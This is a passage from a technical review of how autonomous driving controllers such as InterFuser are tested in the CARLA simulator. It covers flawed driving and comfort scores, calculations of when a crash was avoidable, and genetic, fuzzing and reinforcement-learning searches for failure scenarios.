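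A high success rate on short routes is also weak evidence of success on long ones. If TFv6 had a 0.86 probability of handling each situation cleanly, and the situations were independent, it would get through 13 in a row on about 14% of attempts. At SparseDriveV2's 70%, the figure would be 1%. *CLEAR* (2026) reports a success rate of 0% on Longest6 v2 for all the earlier controllers in its comparison. CLEAR's own controllers, which continued training by trial and error in the simulator, did better.

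### A comfort score for standing still

Bench2Drive also reports comfort, using a test from nuPlan, a benchmark for planners. The test checks six quantities: forward and sideways acceleration, forward jerk, total jerk, how fast the car turns, and how fast that turning rate changes. The limits come from recordings of human drivers. Bench2Drive cuts each drive into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if all six quantities stay within their limits in every frame. The comfort score is the share of comfortable segments.

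Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that this score mostly measured how long a car stood still. Across the eight systems, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary.

Programming errors and the one-second segments together caused this. Besides assuming the wrong logging rate, the code compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large relative to the limits. It also skipped a step in calculating the change in the turning rate, and smoothed each segment separately over too short a window. As a result, almost every segment in which the car moved failed the test, while a stationary car always passed.

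Suppose one car finishes its route in 20 seconds, and another drives for 20 seconds, gets stuck and waits 180 seconds for the run to end. If every moving segment fails and every stationary segment passes, the first car has a comfort score of 0% and the second has 90%.

Correcting the code reduced the correlation only to 0.66, because a stationary car still gained a comfortable segment every second. The researchers therefore divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length and counted the comfortable ones. A stationary car enters no new stretches, so waiting no longer adds to the count. The researchers also pooled the stretches from all routes, so a car that gets stuck after a few metres contributes only those few metres. With both changes, the correlation fell to 0.06.

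| System | Time stationary (%) | Original comfort score | Corrected comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 47.6 | 46.0 | 37.2 |
| UniAD | 45.7 | 39.3 | 72.9 |
| SimLingo | 32.2 | 31.7 | 25.9 |
| CaRL | 24.8 | 22.8 | 71.8 |
| Orion | 23.1 | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| PDM-Lite | 20.4 | 22.8 | 35.8 |
| TFv6 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 29.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 50.3 |

With the corrected metric, and after allowing for differences in speed, the researchers found no conflict between driving well and driving comfortably, although faster systems tended to be less comfortable. The original scores had suggested such a conflict because systems with high driving scores had low comfort scores. With only eight systems, the researchers could easily have missed a weaker conflict. The low correlation of 0.06 also doesn't show that the new score matches what passengers feel, because the researchers designed the metric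 to remove the effect of standing still.

Researchers can easily correct old comfort scores if they logged the car's motion in every frame, because they don't need to rerun the simulation. Without those logs, it is best to disregard the scores. The CLAP-AD paper leaves comfort out for this reason, but *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (November 2026) still uses the official code.

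### What to publish beside the score

The Leaderboard software already writes much of the necessary information to a file. For each route, CARLA Leaderboard lists the completion, the penalty factor, the place of every infraction and the reason the run ended. It also gives infractions per kilometre and standard deviations for the whole test. A paper that reports a driving score should publish at least the following:

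- **The scoring rules:** the benchmark and its version, the penalty formula, any changed coefficients, the treatment of slow driving, and any corrections to the harness.
- **Completion and penalty factor for every route,** because their averages don't determine the score.
- **The success rate and the number of routes,** with a definition of success.
- **Infractions by type,** as counts and per kilometre. All of Bench2Drive's routes together come to only about 33 km, so 0.03 pedestrian collisions per kilometre is a single collision.
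- **How runs ended,** so that a reader can distinguish a car that got stuck from one that left its route.
- **Speed relative to other traffic,** because a car can avoid many infractions by crawling.

The last item can explain why a system with a high driving score still fails many routes. Bench2Drive-Speed is a set of 48 routes on which the controller is given a target speed. In the comparison by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, SparseDriveV2 had the highest driving score on these routes, at 94.63, but succeeded on only 60.41% of them. The routes it failed must have averaged about 86 points, yet ignoring a single stop sign lowers a route's score to 80 at most. Most of the failures were therefore probably caused by something the driving score doesn't measure. Speed is the obvious candidate, since SparseDriveV2 was the slowest system in the comparison relative to other traffic.

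A tester can also measure directly whether a controller stops when it should. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) criticises the driving score for mixing up different decisions and proposes "failure-boundary profiles" as a supplement. The tester varies a situation step by step, for example by changing the size of a gap in oncoming traffic, and records where the controller switches from going to stopping. Repeating the measurement after an update shows whether this boundary has moved. After two more rounds of training, a warehouse robot got better at passing through open gaps but no longer stopped at any of the blocked ones. The tester still has to decide which gaps count as usable, and the paper presents its own margins as conventions.

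## Choosing test situations in which a crash was avoidable

CARLA's driving score deducts the same amount for a collision whether or not a careful driver could have avoided it. Suppose a test makes a parked car pull out 1 m in front of InterFuser, which is driving at 5 m/s and needs 2.3 m to stop. Unless there is room to swerve, InterFuser will hit the car, and so would a better controller in the same position. The tester therefore learns nothing from the crash about how well InterFuser drives.

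*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls this a *false rejection* and collects evidence that tests often fail a controller for other cars' mistakes. In one experiment, a program placed other cars at random and made them drive at constant speed. The other cars caused all 1,109 of the resulting crashes. AV-Fuzzer, a program that searches for crashes, reported 192, and other cars were at fault in 151 of them. Some of these crashes may still have been avoidable.

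A crash should count against a controller only if the test case was *potentially safe*, meaning that at least one way of driving avoids a crash and obeys the rules. Whether a test case is potentially safe depends on when it begins. If it begins 1 m from a parked car, no driver can avoid the crash by braking, but a driver who had slowed down earlier might have avoided it.

### The ten staged situations of Leaderboard 1.0

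Version 1.0 of the CARLA Leaderboard defines ten types of dangerous situation that a benchmark can stage along its routes. They come from 37 typical pre-crash situations listed by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that only five of the ten types are potentially safe.

| Type | What happens | Potentially safe? |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Three patches of damaged road lie 14, 48 and 74 m ahead | Unknown |
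| C2 | A vehicle 25 m ahead drives at 10 m/s and brakes hard before the next junction | Yes |
| C3 | A pedestrian runs across the road | Unknown |
| C4 | A cyclist crosses at 10 m/s just after a junction | Unknown |
| C5 | A vehicle 35 m ahead brakes while another drives in the next lane | Yes |
| C6 | A stationary vehicle blocks the lane, and another approaches in the oncoming lane | Yes |
| C7 | Cross traffic enters the junction as if running a red light | Unknown |
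| C8 | The car turns left across oncoming traffic | Yes |
| C9 | The car turns right while the lights also let traffic from the left go straight on | Unknown |
| C10 | The car crosses a junction without traffic lights | Yes |

In C2, C5 and C6, the staged vehicles have priority, so the ego vehicle is responsible for handling the conflict. C8 and C10 involve only self-driving vehicles that start from a standstill under normal conditions. In C3 and C4, a pedestrian or cyclist breaks the rules. C1, C7 and C9 involve a damaged road or abnormal traffic lights. A crash in these last five types may still be avoidable, but the Leaderboard doesn't check whether it was.

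A tester can sometimes calculate whether a crash was avoidable. On a two-lane road with one lane between the car and the right shoulder, the code for C3 places the pedestrian 13.5 m ahead and makes them run at 3.8 m/s. InterFuser has ample room to stop from 5 m/s if it detects the pedestrian promptly. A car at 50 km/h needs about 18 m to stop, so it can't stop before the pedestrian's path. Whether braking can prevent a crash in this staged event therefore depends on how fast the controller drives.

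A potentially safe situation can also be too easy. In C2, the vehicle ahead drives at twice InterFuser's top speed, so it pulls away, and InterFuser later comes upon a vehicle that has already braked. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* uses the term *false acceptance* for a pass that doesn't show good driving. Suppose two cars approach a merge point at the same constant speed, and they collide only if both are within 5 m of it at the same time. If their distances from the merge point differ by more than 10 m, they miss each other even if neither driver reacts. A useful test case must therefore make the ego vehicle fail unless it changes its speed.

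Most staged situations in common benchmarks are of the unknown kind. Town05 Long contains 688 staged situations, and 530 of them belong to C1, C3, C4, C7 or C9. None of the four benchmarks that Li and colleagues ran includes C6, and only one includes C2 and C5.

### Calculating when waiting and going are safe

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to construct test cases that are both difficult and potentially safe. They call it *critical configuration testing* in their later study of InterFuser. The method uses three vehicles: the ego vehicle, an arriving vehicle that has priority, and a stationary vehicle on the ego vehicle's route, beyond the point where the two routes meet. The ego vehicle must either wait for the arriving vehicle or go first.

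The *critical zone*, of length c, is the stretch in which the two moving vehicles could collide. The ego vehicle starts at distance x_e from it, with speed v_e. The arriving vehicle starts at distance x_a from the zone and approaches at the highest permitted speed, v_a. The stationary vehicle is at distance x_f beyond the zone.

Whether the ego vehicle can wait or go safely also depends on how it brakes and accelerates, which three functions describe:

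- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
- T(v, x) is the time it takes to cover distance x when it accelerates from speed v.
- V(v, x) is its speed at the end of that distance.

For an end-to-end controller, the researchers have to measure these functions. They find B(v) by placing an obstacle in front of the moving car and increasing the distance until the controller stops the car in time. They let the car accelerate on a clear road to find T and V.

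The conditions are then:

- **Waiting** is safe if B(v_e) ≤ x_e.
- **Going first at a crossing** is safe if v_a × T(v_e, x_e + c) ≤ x_a. The ego vehicle has then left the zone before the arriving vehicle reaches it.
- **Going first in a merge** is safe if v_a × T(v_e, x_e + c) + B(v_a) ≤ x_a. The arriving vehicle ends up behind the ego vehicle and needs room to brake.
- **Going** also requires B(V(v_e, x_e + c)) ≤ x_f, so that the ego vehicle can stop behind the stationary one.

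For merges and crossings, the researchers start the ego vehicle exactly at its braking distance, x_e = B(v_e), so by the calculation it can wait whatever the other distances are. They then vary x_a and x_f around the smallest values at which going is also safe, because a controller has to judge speeds and distances most precisely there.

At traffic lights, the test begins when the light turns yellow. CARLA's yellow phase lasts 3 s, and all lights then stay red for 2 s. A car that drives through must enter the junction within 3 s and leave it within 5 s.

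### The merging case in numbers

In one merging test, InterFuser controls a vehicle stopped at the edge of a main road. The vehicle's braking distance is zero, so it can safely stay where it is. InterFuser also controls the arriving vehicle, which approaches at 5 m/s.

The critical gap, the smallest x_a at which InterFuser can safely go first, is 11.3 m. From a standstill, InterFuser takes 1.8 s to cover 5 m. At 5 m/s, the arriving vehicle travels 9.0 m in that time and then needs another 2.3 m to stop, for a total of 11.3 m. InterFuser leaves the zone at about 5 m/s, so the stationary vehicle must be at least 2.3 m beyond the zone.

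The value of 1.8 s implies that the critical zone is 5 m long, but the paper gives a length only for crossings, where it is 20 m. For a merge from 4 m/s, the paper's numbers imply a length close to zero. InterFuser then starts 1.9 m before the zone, and the critical gap is 4.2 m. Subtracting the 2.3 m of braking leaves 1.9 m, which the arriving vehicle covers in about 0.4 s. In that time, InterFuser also covers roughly 1.9 m, which takes it only to the start of the zone.

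With a 5 m zone, InterFuser would have to cover 6.9 m, which takes about 1.3 s, and the critical gap would be almost 9 m. This fits the test results better. When the stationary vehicle was at least 40 m away, InterFuser crashed in 64 of 65 runs with a gap of 7.5 m and merged safely in every run with a gap of 10 m. The crashes count against InterFuser under either value, because it could have waited.

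The merging condition, as printed in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, omits the arriving vehicle's braking distance. Without that term, the critical gap for merging from a standstill would be 9.0 m, and InterFuser, which always waited at 10 m, would count as overcautious there.

From a standstill, InterFuser covers the first 6 m in 2.0 s and the remaining 14 m of the zone in 2.8 s at 5 m/s. During these 4.8 s, the arriving vehicle travels 24.0 m, which matches the paper's critical gap for crossings.

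### InterFuser's results

Li and colleagues mostly varied the gap from 0 to 40 m and the distance to the stationary vehicle from 0 to 520 m. They ran every test case five times because identical runs can end differently.

In merging tests from a standstill, InterFuser waited safely when the gap was 10 m or less and nearly always merged safely when it was 12.5 m or more. At the critical gap of 11.3 m, it crashed in 19 of 70 runs. A random drive would rarely produce a gap of exactly this size, so the researchers calculate it first.

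In the lane-change test, InterFuser was driving at 4 m/s and had to move into a lane where another vehicle was approaching from behind. The critical gap was 19.2 m. Most crashes occurred at a gap of 15 m, where InterFuser should have waited but often changed lanes. Some occurred at 20 and 25 m, where it had enough room. At 30 m and above, every lane change was safe.

At crossings with a yield sign, InterFuser never waited safely. From a standstill, it drove into the junction even when the arriving vehicle was 2.5 m from the critical zone or already at its edge, and most of these runs ended in a crash. When the gap was between 5 and about 25 m, it usually crossed without a crash, but both vehicles were in the critical zone at the same time, which breaks one of the test's rules. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives a failure rate of 65.5% for these crossings. Most of these failures broke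 that rule without a collision.

When the stationary vehicle was directly behind the junction, InterFuser usually entered the junction and blocked it, even with a gap of 40 m. A driver should stay out of a junction until there is room to leave it.

The range of InterFuser's object map may partly explain why it failed to wait safely. The map reaches only 10 m to each side, so the safety controller can't react to vehicles further away. However, MILE and Transfuser, which have no such module, also failed to wait safely, so the map's range is unlikely to be the only cause.

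**Crossing with traffic lights.** InterFuser passed 28 of the 30 test cases, apparently its best result. In the other two, it started from a standstill with the stationary vehicle less than 3 m beyond the junction, and it didn't leave the junction in time. Because InterFuser drove into the junction in all 30 cases, the researchers also tested it with a light that was already red, and it still crossed.

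The safety controller should stop the car whenever the predicted light isn't green, so the network probably predicted the wrong state. A tester who had looked only at the critical cases would have concluded that InterFuser judges yellow lights well, but a controller that ignores the light would behave the same way in those cases.

### Crashes in easier cases

If a controller can merge safely with a gap of 15 m and a stationary vehicle 200 m away, it should also merge safely when the stationary vehicle is 240 m away, because any way of driving that is safe in the first case is also safe in the second. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* calls a controller *rational* if passing a hard case means that it also passes the easier ones. InterFuser was not rational in this sense. From a standstill with a 15 m gap, it merged safely in all five runs with the stationary vehicle at 200 m but crashed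 in one of five at 240 m. The paper lists three more such cases for merges from a standstill.

These crashes were certainly avoidable, since InterFuser had driven safely in a harder case. But they had little to do with judging the gap. The merging car, driven by InterFuser, completed the merge, drove on and stopped behind the stationary vehicle. The arriving vehicle, also driven by InterFuser, then hit the merged car from behind. Moving the stationary vehicle therefore also moves the place where both cars have to stop.

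Transfuser's results suggest that the stationary vehicle's location on the road matters. When Transfuser merged from 4 m/s with gaps of 15 and 20 m, it crashed in all ten runs when the stationary vehicle was at 440 m, but in none when it was at 400 or 480 m. Something about the road at that spot, such as a bend, may have caused the crashes. They are still real failures, because a controller should be able to stop behind another car anywhere. But a longer distance does not necessarily make a test case easier if it also changes the stretch of road.

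### Seven other systems

The researchers have applied the method to four end-to-end controllers and four modular systems (Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL). In the table, the number before a plus sign is the percentage of test cases that failed around the switch from waiting to going. The number after it is the percentage that failed even though the system had passed a harder case.

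| System | Merging | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.1 + 1.7 | 12.5 + 3.8 | 65.5 | 6.7 |
| MILE | 9.5 | Never changes lane | 60.3 | 16.0 + 7.3 |
| Transfuser | 6.8 + 4.2 | Never changes lane | 71.5 | Always waits |
| LMDrive | 2.5 + 4.9 | Never changes lane | Unsafe or off route in nearly all cases | Unsafe or off route in all cases |
| Apollo | 0.8 (and 12.7 overcautious) | 29.4 + 3.9 | 55.4 | 27.9 |
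| Autoware | 18.0 | Never changes lane | 61.2 | 16.7 |
| CARLA autopilot | 9.0 | 17.5; never changes lane from half of the starting states | 47.5 | Never crosses from half of the starting states |
| LGSVL autopilot | 31.5 | 10.5 | 58.1 | Unsafe from all starting states |

Five of the eight systems failed cases that were easier than ones they had passed: all four end-to-end controllers and Apollo.

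MILE and LMDrive can't change lanes even on an empty road. Transfuser can change lanes, but only if the stationary vehicle in its lane is at least 45 m away, and the test places it much closer. LMDrive, which is built on a large language model, often turned right at a crossing when its route went straight, and sometimes ended up on the sidewalk.

Transfuser's top speed is 4 m/s, so it needs at least 5 s to cross the 20 m zone and can't leave in time. Li and colleagues therefore consider Transfuser right to wait at traffic lights, while *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* counts this waiting as a failure to make progress.

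Li and colleagues conclude that modular systems and end-to-end controllers have similar overall failure rates and that their handling of critical situations doesn't distinguish them. They do find differences in simpler tasks. Three of the modular systems could wait safely at a yield sign, but none of the end-to-end controllers could. Only end-to-end controllers left the road or took the wrong route.

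The percentages are weak evidence that the groups are equal, because they depend on which distances the researchers chose. Ten more test cases with large gaps would probably have lowered every system's failure rate in merging. The test conditions also differ in difficulty. None of the end-to-end controllers drives faster than 6.5 m/s, whereas the researchers measured the braking of Apollo and Autoware from 30 m/s.

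### The same controllers on the Leaderboard

Li and colleagues also ran the four end-to-end controllers on four benchmarks for Leaderboard 1.0. These are their driving scores:

| Controller | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 |
| Transfuser | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 |
| MILE | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 |

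The researchers then examined each crash with a vehicle or pedestrian. Background vehicles had caused 25 of the 104 such crashes in ordinary traffic, but the score does not account for who caused a crash. Transfuser came second on every benchmark even though it caused the most crashes in ordinary traffic, including 15 on Longest6 while simply following its lane.

MILE had 2 crashes in ordinary traffic on Town05 Long but 40 in the staged situations, and it is not known which of those 40 could have been avoided. The researchers point out that some are hard to avoid because a staged pedestrian or cyclist keeps moving and can run into the side of the car.

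But the other controllers' results suggest that most of MILE's crashes were avoidable. On Longest6, MILE crashed in 55 of the 116 situations with a running pedestrian, InterFuser in 4 and Transfuser in 2. MILE drives somewhat faster, and no two controllers reach a staged event in the same way, so these results don't prove that any single crash was avoidable. Still, a tester who can't calculate whether a crash was avoidable can get a rough idea by running several controllers through the same situations.

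The Leaderboard missed most of the failures that the critical cases revealed. It recorded no merging crashes for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, and no crashes at priority junctions for InterFuser or LMDrive. Its traffic rarely produces the exact distances at which these controllers fail.

It did reveal problems that the critical cases had not. InterFuser ran between 0.11 and 0.69 red lights per kilometre, at least five times the rate in Shao and colleagues' ablation study. When it stopped at a red light, it usually stopped in the middle of the road rather than at the entrance to the junction. It then often waited through several light cycles, and on Town05 Long it ran out of time on five of the ten routes. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing both ordinary and extreme situations.

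### Objections to the method

The calculation assumes that the arriving car approaches at a constant top speed, but the controller under test also drives this car. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because every moving car has a safe way to drive, so any crash is the tested controller's fault, whichever car causes it.

This answer works only for crashes. If InterFuser pulls out too early and the arriving car, also driven by InterFuser, brakes in time, the test records a safe merge, although a less attentive driver might have crashed. The arriving car is also as slow as the ego vehicle. In ordinary city traffic at 50 km/h, it would travel 25 m in the 1.8 s that InterFuser needs and another 18 m or so before stopping, so the critical gap would grow from 11.3 m to about 43 m. A tester could repeat the merges with a scripted car at realistic speeds to see whether InterFuser waits for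 it.

**The measured limits depend partly on the controller.** B(v) describes how well InterFuser brakes, but the car may be able to stop sooner. InterFuser needs 2.3 m to stop from 5 m/s, while a driver who braked at 8 m/s² would need 1.6 m. If an obstacle appears 2 m ahead, the method treats the crash as unavoidable, although a better controller could have prevented it. A controller that brakes weakly thus gets an easier test. In the lane change, the critical gap ranges from 15.4 m for Transfuser to 25.6 m for MILE, so the controllers don't face the same test cases.

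The measurements are also less stable than the formulas imply. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* found that seven of the eight systems, including InterFuser, brake differently from the same speed depending on whether the test starts at that speed or the car has already been slowing down. Apollo needed 26 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when the test started at that speed than when it had begun braking at 30 m/s. All eight systems were similarly inconsistent when accelerating. The CARLA autopilot crossed a junction safely from 5 m/s, but crashed when a new test started from a state it had passed through during that crossing.

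The researchers reply that they use the calculated values only as a guide and test a range of distances around them. Checking whether a controller passes easier cases than the ones it has already passed doesn't require these values. The calculation worked reasonably well for InterFuser. At the yield sign, InterFuser always crossed safely when the gap was at least 30 m and it had room to leave the junction. The calculated limits were 24.0 and 21.9 m for the two starting speeds.

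In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues justify using only three vehicles in a test. Traffic rules differ by type of road or junction, so a tester can check each type separately. Drivers can react only to what is in view, and they are responsible only for the space that the rules assign to them. If every vehicle drives safely within its own space, traffic as a whole is safe. In each type of conflict, the only vehicles that matter are the first one arriving and the first one ahead.

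The researchers' own tests show that LMDrive doesn't behave this way, although this is a reasonable account of how a driver should behave. In one merge, it went ahead of a vehicle that was 35 m away. When the researchers added a second vehicle 10 m behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the second vehicle should have made no difference. Some systems passed a test case but failed it after the researchers rotated the whole arrangement on the map. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) accepts that AI drivers aren't consistently rational, and that a pass in a critical case therefore doesn't show that the controller will handle a simpler one.

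Test cases with three vehicles are enough to prove that a controller has a fault, because a crash in a potentially safe case is a failure however simple the case is. To conclude that a controller is safe, a tester would also have to run the easier cases and add vehicles that shouldn't affect the decision. Pedestrians and cyclists would need separate tests, since these test cases include only vehicles.

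## Searching for scenarios that make the controller fail

A test that adds one car, one pedestrian and adjustable weather to InterFuser's route can easily have ten parameters. If nine of them take five values each and the tenth takes three, there are about 5.9 million combinations. At 30 seconds per simulation, running them all would take more than five years.

Random sampling covers only some of the combinations, but most of the testing time still goes to uneventful drives. In *EpiTESTER*, Lu, Ali and Yue (2023) collected about 25,000 random samples of InterFuser driving with an added car and pedestrian nearby. InterFuser came within 5 m of another object in only about 5,000 of them.

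A guided search uses the results of earlier simulations to choose the next ones. The tester decides what the search may change, what score guides it and when it stops, and a poor choice can make it find fewer failures than random sampling. *DriveTester* (Cheng, Zhou and Xie, 2024) compared random sampling with four guided tools, running each for two hours in two situations. Random sampling found 44 violations in the first situation and 40 in the second. Three of the guided tools found more, up to 55 and 69, but the fourth, DriveFuzz, found only 32 and 30. These tests used the modular system Apollo without its perception, so the ranking may differ for InterFuser, but a study of a new search method should still include random sampling as a baseline.

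### Evolving a test case

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of random test cases and runs each one. It scores the results, keeps the best cases, combines pairs of them and changes some values at random. Then it runs the new generation. For example, combining a test case where a car cuts in with one where a pedestrian steps out may produce a case with both hazards.

The score has to measure how close each case came to a failure. If it recorded only whether a crash occurred, nearly every case in the first generation would score zero, and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between them. Many searches therefore use the minimum distance between the ego vehicle and any other object, so that passing a car at 2 m counts as closer to a crash than passing it at 6 m.

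*ISS-Scenario* (Li et al.) used this score to test InterFuser and TCP in four situations, including a pedestrian crossing the road. The tests varied three parameters: the starting distance, the distance at which the other road user begins to move, and that road user's speed. The genetic algorithm found many more collisions than random sampling, though the paper shows the totals only in a chart. With so few parameters, a tester could also run a complete grid. Ten values for each parameter would require 1,000 simulations, and the results would show both the location and the limits of the dangerous region.

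Lu and colleagues varied ten parameters. Five describe a pedestrian's position, direction and speed, three describe a car's position and first manoeuvre, and two set the height of the sun and the density of the fog. They chose four starting situations that InterFuser handled safely without these additions. Each search ran 50 generations of 20 test cases, or 1,000 simulations, and they repeated it ten times per situation. They then ran each search's resulting test case another 30 times.

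EpiTESTER adds gene silencing, which prevents its genetic algorithm from changing some parameters. A neural network uses the camera and lidar data to estimate how much each parameter contributes to a close approach. The algorithm then changes the influential parameters more often. Lu and colleagues compared EpiTESTER with an ordinary genetic algorithm and with a version of EpiTESTER that silences each parameter with a probability of 50%.

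The paper compares collisions by effect size instead of by count. For a yes-or-no outcome, this effect size equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two collision rates, so a value of 0.658 means a difference of about 32 percentage points. The table shows how much more often EpiTESTER's test cases led to a collision in the repeated runs.

| Starting situation | Compared with the ordinary genetic algorithm | Compared with equal silencing |
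|---|---|---|
| Two lane changes on a four-lane one-way road | +32 points | +7 points |
| Two-way road with one lane each way | +40 points | +15 points |
| Two-way road leading into a one-way road | +23 points | 0 points |
| Two-way road with two lanes each way | +32 points | +1 point |

On average, EpiTESTER gained 32 points over the ordinary algorithm but only 5 over equal silencing. Most of the improvement therefore came without the neural network. (The paper's combined result for all four situations gives nearly the same two averages the other way round, so its rows for the two baselines are probably swapped.)

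The budget of 1,000 simulations doesn't include collecting the network's training data. Lu and colleagues trained the network on the close approaches among their 25,000 random samples. If each sample took one simulation, collecting them took more than half as many simulations as all 40 EpiTESTER searches together.

The choice of score also affects which failures a search finds. In this study, minimum distance correlated almost perfectly with collisions but hardly at all with the share of the route completed. The ordinary algorithm produced some test cases in which traffic blocked InterFuser, while EpiTESTER produced crashes, after which InterFuser sometimes kept driving. A tester looking for cases where InterFuser gets stuck would need a different score.

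Lu and colleagues stop each search after a fixed number of simulations, even if it is still improving. A search can also stall earlier if its whole population gathers around one failure. To deal with this, *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) pauses to try many small changes to any promising near miss, and restarts from random cases when the score stops improving. It ends after a set number of generations. None of these rules can show that the search has found every failure.

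### Fuzzing with feedback from the drive

Fuzzing means feeding a program altered inputs until it fails. Driving fuzzers often use genetic algorithms too. SimADFuzz, by Yang and colleagues, also chooses what to change next using a record of how every vehicle moved during the drive.

Each of the program's test cases contains InterFuser's route, the routes of two NPC vehicles and ten pedestrians, and the weather. After a run, the program removes any NPC vehicle that moved less than 10 m in total or kept driving away from InterFuser, because such vehicles are unlikely to cause a conflict. It replaces them with vehicles on new routes. When the program combines two test cases, it looks for an NPC vehicle in one that would cross InterFuser's path in the other, and moves that vehicle into the other test case.

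The program uses four scores to select test cases. The first is the probability of a violation, which a neural network predicts from the positions, speeds, accelerations and headings over the whole drive. The second comes from a classifier that evaluates the shape of the route. The other two are the minimum distance and the number of distinct violations. The program favours test cases that no other case matches or beats on all four scores.

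Yang and colleagues gave SimADFuzz and three earlier fuzzers six hours each on the same map:

| Tool | Unique violations | Share of the map that InterFuser drove on |
|---|---|---|
| SimADFuzz | 35 | 61% |
| TM-Fuzzer | 26 | 25% |
| DriveFuzz | 18 | 14% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 3 | 3% |

The paper states that SimADFuzz found 32 more violations than AV-Fuzzer, 27 more than DriveFuzz and 9 more than TM-Fuzzer, but by its own totals the lead over DriveFuzz is 17.

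The tools rank in the same order by violations as by map coverage, perhaps partly because of how violations are counted. Violations count as distinct if they happen at different times or places. If InterFuser crosses the solid line on every tight right turn, a tool that sends it around 20 such turns finds 20 violations. AV-Fuzzer never changes InterFuser's route, so it had little chance of a high count. SimADFuzz's total consists of 20 illegal lane crossings, 11 cases of getting stuck and 4 collisions.

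SimADFuzz's lead over TM-Fuzzer, 35 violations to 26, could also be due to chance, since the paper mentions no repeated searches. If violations occur independently at a steady rate, the two counts have standard deviations of about 6 and 5, and their difference has one of about 8, only slightly less than the lead of 9. In a separate three-hour comparison, SimADFuzz found 24 violations, while a version that selected and changed test cases at random found 14.

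Before searching, Yang and colleagues also had to train SimADFuzz's two predictors on 1,000 extra drives of up to two minutes each, or as much as 33 hours of simulated driving. The six-hour budget apparently excludes this time. A tester who runs many searches can reuse the predictors, but for a single search it might be better to spend that time on more test cases.

None of the four tools caught InterFuser running a red light. Yang and colleagues attribute this to InterFuser's low speed and its cautious threshold for detecting red lights. But in the benchmark runs by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, InterFuser ran at least one red light every nine kilometres. The search may have had too little guidance towards this failure, because only the count of violations includes red-light offences, and that count doesn't change when InterFuser nearly runs a red light.

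### Choosing manoeuvres during the drive

The searches described so far set up the traffic before the drive begins. Reinforcement learning can instead train a program, called an agent, to direct the other cars while InterFuser drives. The agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions bring the highest total reward. In a test, it earns rewards when InterFuser drives badly.

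In Wu and colleagues' study of interdependent requirements, the agent directs two NPC vehicles. At each step it receives 40 numbers that describe the motion of these vehicles and the car under test. It then gives one NPC vehicle one of six instructions: keep the lane, change to the left, change to the right, speed up, slow down or brake hard. The agent therefore has twelve possible actions at each step, which makes 12⁵, or 248,832, possible sequences over the maximum of five steps. Wu and colleagues trained the agent for 1,200 episodes and then tested it for 100.

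The study combined the five requirements, such as keeping a safe distance and driving smoothly, into ten pairs and tested each pair on six roads. Each requirement gives the agent a reward of at most 1 per step, except that a collision gives a reward of 10 if the requirement concerns distance or time to collision. If the agent receives the average of the rewards for distance and jerk, a collision is worth at least 5, which is the most it can earn in five steps without one. This gives the agent a strong incentive to cause a collision. If the pair is jerk and speed difference, the agent gets no bonus for a collision.

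Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training on a pair. One agent receives the average of the two rewards as a single number. The other keeps a separate estimate for each requirement and practises with different weightings of the two. In a pilot study, both clearly outperformed random search. These are the results of the main study, averaged over all pairs and roads:

| Normalised mean | Separate rewards | Combined reward |
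|---|---|---|
| Violations of one requirement | 0.595 | 0.561 |
| Severity of these violations | 0.543 | 0.586 |
| Violations of both requirements at once | 0.323 | 0.272 |
| Severity of these violations | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Episodes with a collision | 0.452 | 0.438 |

The researchers normalised the values to lie between 0 and 1, so 0.452 does not mean that InterFuser crashed in 45% of episodes. If 0 stood for no collisions and 1 for 20 collisions per 100 episodes, for example, 0.452 would stand for about nine collisions per 100 episodes.

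Separate rewards led to slightly more violations, and the combined reward led to more severe ones. Both differences are statistically significant but small. With separate rewards, the odds of violating one requirement were 1.15 times as high as with the combined reward, and the odds of violating both at once were 1.27 times as high. Both ratios are below 1.68, the study's threshold for a small effect. The number of collisions did not differ significantly.

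The results differed widely between pairs of requirements, which the overall averages don't show. For jerk and speed difference, the odds of a collision were about 13 times as high with separate rewards, but for time to collision and jerk, they were only half as high. A tester who cares about two particular requirements should therefore look at the results for that pair, or try both kinds of training.

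### Testing again around a near miss

A drive without a crash may still contain moments when a small change would have caused one. Foresee, a program by Naziri, Stocco and colleagues, looks for these moments and tests only the few seconds around them. This is faster than testing whole drives, for which Naziri and colleagues cite earlier results of about 19 minutes per violation with DriveFuzz and 20 simulations per failure with AV-Fuzzer.

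The method, which they call misbehaviour forecasting, has four steps:

1. It goes through the log of a crash-free drive and lists every vehicle that came within 10 m of the ego vehicle and every pedestrian within 50 m.
2. It checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's path. If they didn't, it slightly changes the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate in the calculation and checks whether the two would have come within 2 m of each other.
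3. It ranks these moments by risk and cuts out a clip of 6 or 10 seconds around the riskiest ones.
4. It runs four altered versions of each clip. In these, it replaces the nearest road user with a similar one, such as a faster car, or gives the nearest vehicle a random steering command.

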